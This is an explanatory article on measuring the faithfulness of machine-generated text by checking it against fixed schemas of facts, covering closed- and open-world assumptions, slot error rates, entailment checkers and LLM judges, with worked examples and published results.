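# Fixed schemas of facts as a way to measure the faithfulness of generated text

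## Faithfulness, schemas and the idea of checking against a list

Many computer programs write text from a source, such as a summary of a news article, a restaurant description from a database entry, or a radiology report from a scan. The text is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it. Language models often add unsupported claims, and people who build or use these systems want to know how often this happens. Counting these claims is hard because free text can contain claims about anything, in any wording, and two careful readers may disagree on how many claims a sentence contains.

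An evaluator can fix the facts beforehand by listing the things a text can state about a restaurant, such as its cuisine and price range, and checking the text against that list. A short program can then do the counting, but the count covers only what is on the list.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A text is *faithful* if its source supports its claims and *factual* if its claims are true. A sentence can have either property without the other.

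*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a detail that is true but unsupported. A BBC article describes how Zac Goldsmith won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but doesn't mention the year of the election. One model's summary, which had other errors, correctly dated the election to 2016. The journalist's own summary also includes "2016". A statement can also be supported by its source but false. A passage in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, London. The passage fully supports the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives in London", which is false because Holmes never existed.

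For the summarization models tested in 2020, the difference between an unsupported addition and a false one mattered little in practice. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. Some of these errors garbled material from the article (*intrinsic* hallucinations) and others brought in material from outside it (*extrinsic* hallucinations). Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong.

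More recent work on question answering shows a much wider gap. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for labelling an answer as a hallucination, given a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if the reference does not support one of its claims. Under the factuality rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific enough to check and turns out false. Both rules pass a bare correct answer, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer with a *true* detail added, which fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factuality rule.

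That one case can have a large effect on the results. A human annotator judged 300 answers from the small open model Mistral-7B for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 153. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the same answers when its prompt set out something like the faithfulness rule, and 176 when its prompt set out the factuality rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 163 and 157, so the effect of the wording can vary greatly between judges. The references were very short, which makes almost any elaboration unsupported. The gap would probably be smaller with a whole article as the source.

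### What evaluators mean by the words

Researchers do not consistently distinguish faithfulness from factuality. The usual word for the failure is *hallucination*, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats as the opposite of faithfulness. It also notes that some researchers take the source itself as the "fact" in factuality, which makes the two properties the same. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which covers both properties.

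The best evidence on actual practice comes from Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* They examined 64 evaluations, published between 2019 and 2024, in which people judged texts for hallucinations. The definitions differed on three points:

- what the annotator compares the text with: the input, outside knowledge, or the rest of the text
- whether a lack of support is enough for an error, or only a contradiction will do
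- how many kinds of error there are

Most evaluations checked the text against the input. Only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge, and for eleven the surveyors could not work out what the annotators had checked against. Five papers gave no definition. One definition, for hospital discharge notes, counted *missing* information as a hallucination. Under another, a text scored 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", and gibberish also scored 1.

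The second point on that list is easy to underrate. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown relative to a stated reference, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues count anything the source fails to support. An invented detail that the source neither supports nor contradicts is therefore an error under the second definition but not the first, so two papers could report very different hallucination rates for the same texts.

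Researchers also disagree on whether a hedged mistake counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 of whom thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

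The meaning of "faithfulness" has also drifted. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, an answer has a faithfulness hallucination if it misinterprets the question. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses the word for accuracy on every question that the model had enough information to answer. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), it means that a model's explanation matches the computation behind its answer, which is a separate research topic. A fixed list of facts can test faithfulness only in the narrow sense, which is that a given source supports the text.

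### Schemas and a small example

A *schema*, sometimes called an *ontology*, is a fixed set of types of thing, attributes and relations in which people can record facts. *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017) uses a simple schema for restaurants with eight attributes: name, type of venue, food, price range, area, a nearby landmark, customer rating, and whether the place is family-friendly. A name can be any string of characters, but food has a *closed vocabulary*, a finite list of allowed labels. In the *E2E Refined Dataset* (2022), a corrected version of the data, these labels are American, Canadian, Chinese, English, fast food, French, Indian, Italian, Japanese and Thai. The food field may also be empty, but a value such as "sushi" is not allowed.

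A fact in a schema is often a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (The Eagle, food, Japanese). A *knowledge graph* is a large store of triples over a fixed set of relations. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a graph whose nodes stand for things and whose edges stand for relations between them, so that "Santiago is the capital of Chile" becomes an edge from one node to another. A knowledge graph is far larger than a restaurant record, but checking a text against either involves the same steps.

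Here is an invented record in the style of the restaurant data:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| name | The Eagle |
| food | Japanese |
| price | cheap |
| area | riverside |

A program might write this sentence from it: "The Eagle serves cheap sushi by the river and is popular with students."

The name and "cheap" match the record exactly. Matching "by the river" to "riverside" takes a small inference, and matching "sushi" to "Japanese" takes a larger one, because the checking program needs a rule that sushi is Japanese food. A Japanese restaurant might serve only noodles, so "sushi" is a more specific claim than the record supports, and once the program converts it to "Japanese", the extra detail goes unchecked. No field covers "popular with students". The full eight attributes would not help, since a customer rating measures how much people like a place, not who they are.

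Descriptions written by people are just as untidy. Novikova and colleagues showed crowd workers pictures of the facts and asked them to write descriptions. For one restaurant with French food, a worker wrote that it provided "wine and cheese". *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) prints another pair from the same data, which matches a record of cheap English food with a sentence about "delicious Tuscan Beef" at £10.50. The record does not include that price, and it is unclear whether Tuscan beef counts as English food. When Novikova and colleagues looked closely at 50 pairs, 18% of the descriptions contained something extra and 22% left something out. Developers train and test their systems on these texts.

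### Map, compare, count

In general, the evaluator (or more often a program) first maps the text to the schema, turning each phrase into an entry such as "food: Japanese". Each entry is then compared with the record, and the matches are counted.

Two ratios come out of the count. *Precision* is the share of the text's claims that the record supports. *Recall* is the share of the record's relevant facts that the text states. If T is the set of entries from the text and R the set of entries in the record, then

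precision = |T ∩ R| / |T|  and  recall = |T ∩ R| / |R|,

where T ∩ R is the set of entries in both, and the bars mean "the number of". Many evaluators combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1, which is low if either one is low. Faithfulness corresponds to precision. But precision alone is easy to maximize by writing very little. The text "The Eagle is cheap" has perfect precision, and it covers one of the three facts recorded about the restaurant.

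Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found this effect in explanations of Formula 1 racing decisions, where timing data yields a full list of the facts that a good explanation should cover. Among six models writing in Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score. The model with the lowest precision, claude-sonnet-4-6, had the highest F1 score. A fixed list has the advantage of supplying the denominator for recall. Without the list, an evaluator can only estimate what a text has left out.

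The procedure can go wrong in three ways.

**The record may be incomplete.** Suppose nobody had filled in The Eagle's area. "By the river" would then match nothing, and it would count as an error under the closed-world assumption, which treats every missing fact as false. That is fair if the writer had only the record to work from, because the phrase had no support. But the phrase would be wrongly counted as an error if the record stood in for a richer source, such as a document or an image, that did contain the fact.

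The schema may be unable to express a claim, such as "popular with students." An evaluator can ignore such phrases, which lets a program invent them without penalty, or count them all as errors, even those that a fuller source would support.

The program's mapping from phrases to schema values may be faulty. It might mark "sushi" as wrong for a Japanese restaurant because it doesn't connect the two, or accept "fish and chips" because it files all fish dishes under "Japanese". Either error distorts the text's score, even though the fault is in the program.

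Malin and colleagues note that programs often extract facts from text incompletely or inaccurately, and that a predefined format for the facts somewhat reduces this problem. It probably does, but a tighter format can also represent fewer unusual claims. An evaluator who simplifies the schema so that text can be mapped to it more reliably will usually leave more of the text uncovered.

### Reliability and validity

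A score should be both reliable and valid. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result, and *validity* is the degree to which the score measures what people take it to measure. A program that counted the capital letters in a restaurant description would be perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took both ideas from the theory behind educational tests and applied them to metrics for generated text.

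Neither reliability nor validity can be taken for granted. Of the 64 human evaluations in Schmidtová and colleagues' survey, 27 gave no figure for agreement between annotators, which is the most basic check of reliability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

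Strong agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels measure what they are meant to measure, either. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, two people labelled the same 300 answers for factual correctness and agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers warn, however, that if the annotators had all applied the faithfulness rule instead, their agreement would not have shown that the labels measured factual correctness.

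A fixed schema helps with reliability. Two people checking The Eagle's food, price and area will rarely disagree, and a fixed program will return the same answer every time. Validity is harder to judge, because fixing the facts also changes, to some extent, what is counted. The evaluator wanted the share of *all* claims that have support, but the schema gives the share of *expressible* claims that match. If a language model makes most of its unsupported claims about things like popularity with students, and the evaluator ignores whatever has no field, the model could make twice as many of them and keep the same score. How much the result changes depends on how much of a text falls outside the schema, and on whether errors are more common there than among the claims the schema covers.

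## When a missing fact counts as false

A claim can fit the schema but match nothing in the record. For example, if a text says The Eagle is by the river but the record's area field is blank, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring the claim. The choice of rule can change which of two systems looks more accurate.

### Three ways to read a gap

The *closed-world assumption* treats a fact as false if the database neither contains it nor implies it. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, explained that people normally read databases this way. His example was an airline database, which lists only the flights that exist. If he found no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103, he would conclude that the flight did not go there. Reiter stressed that the rule presumes "no gaps in our knowledge" of the subject.

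Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact is unknown. Reiter's example is a school database with four teachers, two of whom are listed as teaching a certain student. If a user asks which teachers do not teach her, the closed-world answer is the other two, but the open-world answer is an empty list because the database contains no explicit statement that anyone doesn't teach her.

The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose all we know about The Eagle is that it serves either Japanese or Chinese food. The database then implies neither "Japanese" nor "Chinese", so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database without such either/or entries.

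Many sources are complete in some places and patchy in others. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a software agent that handled this problem while working with files on Unix computers. After running a command that lists every file in a directory, the agent could rule out any other file there, but it had no new information about other directories. It therefore kept a second database of notes on where its information was complete. The agent treated a missing fact as false if a note covered it and as unknown otherwise. This is the *local closed-world assumption*, and evaluators usually apply it to whole relations.

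To compare the three rules, let K be the set of facts in the database and C the list of relations that someone has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test of whether language models follow these rules, includes the following example. A record shows that a piece of software, Service F, passed its unit tests, but contains nothing about whether Service F is approved for deployment.

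| Assumption | If a fact is not in K | Does Service F have approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-world | It is false | No |
| Open-world | It is unknown | Unknown |
| Local closed-world | It is false if its relation is in C, and unknown otherwise | No if approvals are in C, otherwise unknown |

The benchmark's actual question is whether Service F may deploy. A rule in the prompt lets a service deploy if it has passed its tests and has approval. Without a recorded approval the rule doesn't apply, so the permission is missing too, and the answer is again "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one. Under the local rule, the answer depends on whether *permissions* are in C. Declaring only approvals complete would leave the answer at "unknown", because the rule gives one way to get permission but doesn't exclude others.

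In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) regard both pure rules as extremes. The open-world rule never allows the answer "no", while the closed-world rule gives a "no" even when nobody knows the answer. They consider the closed-world rule reasonable for a company's list of employees but unrealistic for a general store of facts about the world.

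### What missing records do to a score

Suppose an evaluator checks a model's claims against an incomplete database and counts every claim without a match as an error. Let p be the share of the model's claims that are true, and c the share of those true claims that the database contains.

It helps to keep truth and recording apart, as *BLADE* (2026), a paper on filling gaps in knowledge graphs, does with two variables. For each claim, y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while o is 1 if the database contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The measured precision is the probability that o = 1:

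P(o = 1) = P(o = 1 | y = 1) × P(y = 1) + P(o = 1 | y = 0) × P(y = 0) = c × p + 0 × (1 − p) = c × p.

The zero assumes that the database contains no false facts. The derivation also assumes no mapping errors, so that every recorded claim is matched to its entry. If the database contained a share f of the model's false claims, the score would rise by f × (1 − p), rewarding the model for repeating the database's mistakes.

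If c were the same for every model, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would survive. But c depends on what a model chooses to mention. Take two invented models that make 100 claims each, where model A mentions rarer facts:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims (p) | 95 | 80 |
| Share of true claims in the database (c) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Claims that match | 57 | 64 |
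| True claims counted as errors | 38 | 16 |
| False claims | 5 | 20 |
| Measured precision | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Model A makes a quarter as many false claims as model B but gets the lower score. It would need c above about 0.67 to score higher than B.

Gaps this large are realistic. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) reported in *Knowledge Vault* that 71% of the people in Freebase, then the largest open knowledge base, had no recorded place of birth. They also noted that collections built by volunteers or from existing databases mostly cover frequently mentioned properties of frequently mentioned things. A model that writes about film stars will therefore tend to have a higher c than an equally accurate model that writes about village doctors.

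A language model can make many true claims that a knowledge graph doesn't record. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) contains 100 million triples extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a random sample, 75.5% of the triples were true, but only 43% of the collection's subjects had an entry in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. If the triples were spread evenly over the subjects, a closed-world check against Wikidata could give a precision of at most 43%. The real figure would depend on how many of the triples concern well-known subjects.

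True facts missing from the database also make up a larger share of the counted errors as models improve. The share of claims marked wrong that are actually false is (1 − p) / (1 − cp), which is 45% when c is 0.60 and p is 0.755. People checked a sample of triples from the successor collection, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), and found that 94.5% were true. At that accuracy and the same c, only about 13% of the counted errors would be false claims, and the rest would be true facts missing from the database.

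If the writer had only the database to work from, as with The Eagle's blank area field, c × p is an unbiased measure of faithfulness.

### A ranking of Olympic sports

The same bias is especially serious for models that predict missing links in knowledge graphs, since these models are meant to find facts that the graph lacks. To test a model, researchers hide some of the known triples and turn each one into a query with a blank, such as (1956 Summer Olympics, sport, ?). The model ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. If the hidden answer has rank r, the model scores 1/r, and the average score over all hidden answers is the *mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR. Other answers that the graph already contains don't count towards the rank.

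Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) examined that Olympic query in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*. The hidden answers were swimming and sailing. A model called BetaE put four other sports above each of them, so both had rank 5 and the score was 20%. The four were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, which were all held at the 1956 Games but were missing from the answer list. Two more missing sports, canoe sprint and cycling, ranked a little lower. With the model's output unchanged, adding all six sports to the list raised the score to 82%.

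The same problem appears in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), where Moon, Kang and Ko asked a different model for places in Quebec. The town of Rosemère ranked 146th, or 9th after they discounted the 137 places above it that the graph already listed. Seven of the eight places still above it really are in Quebec, so its proper rank is 2.

Yang and colleagues also worked out how the score should behave on average. Their approximation is

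MRR ≈ [ln(ℓ) + ln(β) + ln(N + 2) + γ] / [β(N + 1)],

where

- ℓ is the model's strength, meaning the probability that it classifies a true answer as true
- β is the share of true answers missing from the graph
- N is the number of true answers to the query
- γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm.

One of their worked examples has β = 0.35 and N = 43. With those values, a model of strength 0.5 scores about 0.17, and a perfect model, which is twice as strong, scores only about 0.22.

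The logarithm appears because two effects nearly cancel. A stronger model is more likely to put a hidden answer in its top group, which raises the score in proportion to ℓ. It also puts more of the *missing* answers there, about ℓβN of them, and these can push the hidden answer down the ranking. The average reciprocal rank within a randomly ordered group of that size is roughly ln(ℓβN) / (ℓβN). Multiplying by ℓ cancels the ℓ in the denominator, so the score grows only logarithmically with ℓ.

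When the curve is nearly flat, a stronger model can easily score below a weaker one by chance. In the example above, suppose the weaker model has strength 0.7 and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of ranking the two in the wrong order. Detecting a difference in strength of 0.05 then takes at least 1,140 queries, and a difference of 0.01 takes 28,500.

More queries won't help if the graph tends to lack the facts that a particular model gets right. Of two equally strong models, the one whose correct answers are more often missing from the graph will usually have the lower expected score. Model A in the table above has this disadvantage. Yang and colleagues point out that this bias could arise if the graph's curators had already used one type of model to fill it in. The facts still missing would then be the ones that this type of model tends to miss, so its correct answers would be in the graph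 more often than its rivals'.

The formula depends on some strong simplifications. It assumes that a model sorts all candidates into "true" and "false" and orders each group at random, whereas real models rank some true answers above others for good reasons. The basic version also assumes that missing facts are unrelated to the model's predictions. It needs many right answers per query and a fair number of missing ones, so it is of little use for relations with one answer, such as place of birth. The researchers' numerical simulations agree with the formula but share most of its assumptions.

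The researchers ran a better test on an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts, where they could derive every true fact and then delete some. They trained 18 models on it. When they removed a quarter of the facts, some saved versions of one model scored higher than a version of another on the full list but lower on the reduced one. The researchers acknowledge that graphs with less regular relations, such as Freebase, might behave differently.

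They recommend adding metrics that put less weight on the very top ranks, which gave steadier results on the family tree. Moon and colleagues later found on the same data that several of these metrics still changed the order of models when facts were missing, and proposed another metric that preserved the order better. A paragraph of text is not a ranked list, so the exact curve matters less there than its cause. In both settings, an evaluator who treats missing facts as false penalizes correct claims, and does so unevenly.

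### Whether a language model follows the rule

Many evaluators now use an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to grade another model's text, to make the comparison. They can tell the judge to treat anything absent from the record as false. Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions.

ClosureBench has 320 scenarios like that of Service F. Each has a closed-world, an open-world and a local closed-world version, for a total of 960 questions. The facts are the same in all three versions, and the prompt specifies which rule applies and which relations are complete. In 192 scenarios, the right answer changes with the rule. The other 128 are controls, where the facts determine the answer under any rule.

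The controls make overall accuracy misleading. A program that interprets every gap the same way, regardless of the prompt, gets 70% of the questions right. The researchers therefore also report the share of the 192 changing scenarios in which a model gets all three versions right, and on this measure the same program scores zero.

| Model | Overall accuracy | All three versions right, changing scenarios | Local rule, complete relation |
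| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% |

The last column covers questions where the local rule applies and the relation is on the complete list, so the right answer is "false". The typical mistake was to answer "unknown". Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect result suggests that the questions are clear and the labels are correct. The test included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how the strongest judges would do.

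This mistake would make a text look more faithful than it is. Suppose 20 of a text's 100 claims are absent from a list that the evaluator has declared complete. A judge with DeepSeek V4 Pro's error rate would mark about 12 of them false and the other 8 unknown. If the evaluator doesn't count the unknowns as unsupported, the reported rate of unsupported claims is 12%, or 13% if the unknowns are also dropped from the total. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, the rate would be 20%.

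Judges also make the opposite mistake. In a variant with two sources, one complete for certain relations and one partial, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a fact's absence from the partial source as proof that it was false in about 30% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but it failed to treat a fact as false in 14% of the cases where its absence from the complete source meant that it was. Two judges with the same instructions could therefore err in different directions, and an evaluator who saw only the final scores might attribute the difference to the texts.

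ClosureBench's scenarios are lists of facts and rules generated from templates. A judge of ordinary prose also has to work out which entry a phrase corresponds to, so these error rates may not carry over. Valjakka and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction can also change a judge's verdicts a great deal. An evaluator could ask the judge only whether the record contains a matching entry, and let ordinary code decide what a missing entry means. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test this combination, but the code would at least apply the same rule every time.

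### Declaring which relations are complete

The bias disappears for relations that the database covers fully, where c equals 1. An evaluator can therefore identify these relations, declare them complete, and count a missing fact as an error only for them.

Razniewski and colleagues describe two kinds of declaration. A *completeness assertion* names a set of facts that the database contains in full, such as all the people whose doctoral work Marie Curie supervised. A *cardinality assertion* gives the true number of facts in a set. If Curie won 37 awards and the database lists two, its completeness for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. The survey calls this share "recall" and keeps "completeness" for the yes-or-no case. Completeness is easy to establish for a relation like place of birth, because everyone has exactly one and a single correct entry is complete.

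For other relations, someone has to decide what a full list would contain. Playing the violin was one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but it is unclear whether going for a walk counts as another. It is also unclear whether Curie's awards should include a prize from her secondary school, or one that she turned down. Razniewski and colleagues conclude that completeness makes sense only for well-defined relations, such as the member countries of the United Nations. An evaluator who scores only those relations gets a cleaner measurement but covers less of the text, and models may be more accurate on well-defined facts than on vague ones.

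Declarations also go out of date. When Golden and colleagues' agent compressed a file, it had to withdraw its note that it had a complete list of the file lengths in that directory. It could keep track because it had caused the change itself. An evaluator isn't notified when a scientist wins another prize, and an outdated declaration brings back the c × p bias without any sign in the score.

Guessing where a database is complete takes less work than declaring it. Dong and colleagues used the name "local closed-world assumption" for a different rule, which relies on such a guess. If Freebase had at least one value for a person's children, they assumed that it had all of them and labelled any claim about another child false. If it had none, they left the claim out. The guess works well for birthplaces but badly for film casts, because Freebase often listed about five actors for films that had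 10 to 20.

They checked the guess against human labels for ten relations, scoring their systems on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). One system predicted facts from other Freebase facts, and another extracted them from web pages. The Freebase-based system led 0.943 to 0.872 with the guessed labels, but the web-based system led 0.852 to 0.843 with human labels. The second gap is small enough to be noise, but the Freebase-based system no longer had a clear lead. More elaborate guesses can do better. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that combines clues such as a person's fame and whether the list has stopped growing. It predicted completeness well for nine of ten relations but failed on spouses.

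Even with correct declarations, some claims remain unknown. Ignoring them all or counting them all as errors has the same drawbacks as for claims that no field covers, but the evaluator can instead report a range. Suppose 3 of model A's 43 unmatched claims and 12 of model B's 36 fall under relations declared complete. Those claims are errors, and the rest are unknown. Model A's precision is then between 57% and 97%, and model B's is between 64% and 88%. The true values of 95% and 80% fall inside those ranges, but the ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't rank the models without checking some of the unknown claims by hand.

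## Counting slots in text written from records

Gaps in the record matter least when the writer had only the record to work from, as in several datasets where each text is a sentence or two about a few recorded facts.

### Three datasets

E2E is the restaurant dataset with eight attributes. *ViGGO* (2019) covers video games and labels each record with one of nine dialogue acts, such as giving an opinion or asking for an explanation. WebNLG uses triples from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia, and has a much larger schema. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) counted 411 relations in WebNLG but only seven in E2E, where the restaurant's name is the subject of every triple.

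| | E2E | ViGGO | WebNLG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schema | 8 attributes | 14 attributes | 411 relations |
| Facts per record | 3–8 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Average words per text | 21–24 | 14–21 | 23–30 |
| Number of texts | 51,426 | 6,900 | about 45,000 |

The lengths are ranges because two papers from the same group give slightly different figures: *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) and *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025).

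### How a slot aligner works

Researchers call an attribute in such a record a *slot*, and the usual measure of accuracy is the *slot error rate*. Definitions vary a little. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, use

slot error rate = (missed + incorrect + repeated slots) / (all slots in the records).

One ViGGO record specifies a question about a type of game and has three slots: an excellent rating, a list of genres and a third-person perspective. A model generated a question about why the user finds indie hack-and-slash adventure games "so amazing". It left out the perspective, so the error rate for this text is one in three.

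To count such errors automatically, Juraska and Walker wrote a *slot aligner*, a program that uses hand-written rules to find the phrase for each slot. The rules depend on the type of slot:

- **Yes or no** (family-friendly, available on Linux). The program searches for a keyword such as "linux" and then checks for a negation nearby. It also checks for words of contrast, so that in "not available on Linux, but there is a Mac version" the "not" doesn't carry over to the Mac.
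- **Numbers.** The program searches for the number itself, with extra rules for units and years, so that '97 matches 1997.
- **Scales** (ratings). It searches for a word that stands for the slot, then for the value or a synonym close by. A dictionary links "amazing" to "excellent" and "mediocre" to "average".
- **Categories** (food). It searches for the exact value or for listed alternatives. A looser setting accepts any one word of the value.
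- **Lists** (genres). It repeats the category search for every item.

If all four recorded slots are treated as categories, the sentence "The Eagle serves cheap sushi by the river and is popular with students" matches "The Eagle" and "cheap" exactly. The words "Japanese" and "riverside" don't appear, so the aligner needs dictionary entries that link them to "sushi" and "by the river". With both entries, it finds all four slots and the error rate is 0%. Without either entry, it counts two slots as missed and the error rate is 50%.

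"Popular with students" affects neither figure because the aligner searches the text for each slot and skips any phrase that has no slot. The sentence could also mention live jazz and a prize-winning chef and still score 0%. A reader who counted price, food, location and popularity as four claims would find at least one unsupported.

Some aligners also miss additions that do have a slot. Suppose the sentence gave The Eagle a five-star rating that isn't in its record. The keyword aligner from *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (2018) would not detect the rating, because it searches only for facts in the record. The organisers of a competition on the E2E data checked entries with a script that can detect an added slot like this, but not the popularity with students.

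### Checking the aligner against people

Juraska and Walker had two people review the errors that their aligner reported. The reviewers confirmed 37 of 38 on ViGGO and all 173 on E2E, and agreed with each other every time. The researchers then annotated small samples of text from scratch to check the overall slot error rates. On E2E, the aligner's rate was 3.98% and the human rate was 3.91%, with a margin of 1.73 points either way. On ViGGO, the rates were 2.77% and 2.19%, with a margin of 1.55 points. The margins are wide, but the aligner was probably close to human accuracy on these texts. This is good evidence that it maps phrases to slots correctly, but it doesn't cover claims with no slot, because the human figure is also a slot error rate.

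The aligner took "dozens of man-hours" to develop. Extending it to a new domain requires assigning each new slot to one of the five types and, usually, adding synonyms. It can misread unusual phrasing. When a model wrote of one game, "I really wish it was available on Steam", the aligner reported an error, although the sentence correctly implies that the game isn't on Steam.

Human writing contains much more of this variety than the output of the systems researchers usually test. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) compared three checkers against expert labels for E2E texts. The table shows how often each checker correctly judged whether a text contained any error.

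| Checker | Output of one system | Texts by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword aligner | 100% | 76.5% |
| Competition script | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Entailment model | 97.8% | 70.0% |

The published precision and recall figures imply that about 10% of the system's texts and 40% of the human texts had errors. A checker that approved everything would have scored about 90% on the system's texts and 60% on the human texts. All three checkers were still useful on the system's output, but on human texts the entailment model scored only ten points higher than a checker that approved everything.

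### Entailment in both directions

The entailment model in that table is Dušek and Kasner's own proposal, which needs far less handcrafting. An *entailment model* judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They took an existing model of this type and used it without further training, in three steps:

1. Turn each triple into a sentence with a template, so that (Blue Spice, area, riverside) becomes "Blue Spice is located in the riverside."
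2. Test whether the generated text implies each of these sentences. Any failure is an omission.
3. Join all the sentences together and test whether they imply the generated text. A failure means that the text contains an unsupported addition.

One example is the text "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", written from a record of a riverside pub. The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text implies the location, but only 0.04 that it implies a pub, so the pub counted as an omission. It gave a probability of 0.11 that the record implies the text, because the record doesn't mention children.

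"Popular with students" should fail the third step in the same way, so this method improves on slot counting. But the third step gives only one verdict for the whole text. It doesn't identify the unsupported phrase, and a text with five additions gets the same result as a text with one.

On E2E, the method agreed with the competition script about 93% of the time on whether a text had an error. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowd workers' ratings just over 75% of the time. Many of its mistakes came from values that need interpretation. For example, it rejected "cheap" for a price under £20 and "adult-only" for a place that isn't family-friendly. Other mistakes came from clumsy templates, such as one for nationality that works for "French" but produces sentences like "She was United States" for other entries.

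The researchers also reread 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the entailment model correct in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG ones. In some of the E2E cases, the model flagged phrases such as "with full service" as unsupported, while the script ignored them.

### Training a checker

A checker can also learn from examples of errors. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) built a text generator called DataTuner and trained a classifier to check its output. They made the training examples by damaging correct texts. They deleted a sentence to simulate an omission, inserted one from another text to simulate an unsupported addition, and swapped values to simulate a wrong fact. Two of the researchers then labelled 120 texts per dataset by hand.

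| Dataset | Learned classifier correct | Hand-written rules correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebNLG | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| E2E (corrected version) | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| ViGGO | 92.5% | 88.3% |

The ViGGO difference could be chance. The 75% for rules on E2E is much lower than the 99.5% in Dušek and Kasner's test, but the samples were very different. Harkous and colleagues deliberately included many texts on which the two methods disagreed, so their figures are useful for comparing the methods but are poor estimates of how often either one fails in ordinary use.

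The rules worked worst on WebNLG's large schema. Only 41.2% of the human-written texts passed, partly because people write "UK" where the record has "United Kingdom". The pass rate was 58.1% for texts from DataTuner, which was trained on the human-written ones. DataTuner's higher rate is more likely due to its more predictable wording than to greater accuracy.

Learned checkers still have the most trouble with additions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained models to list every correct, incorrect, omitted and extra triple in a text. On artificially damaged WebNLG texts, their largest Qwen3 model had an F1 score of 97% for omitted and incorrect triples and 81% for extra ones. GPT-5.1, given only a prompt, scored 82% for omitted triples and 18% for extra ones. The test is harsher for extra triples because a model has to compose them in exactly the expected words, while it can copy omitted ones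 from the record.

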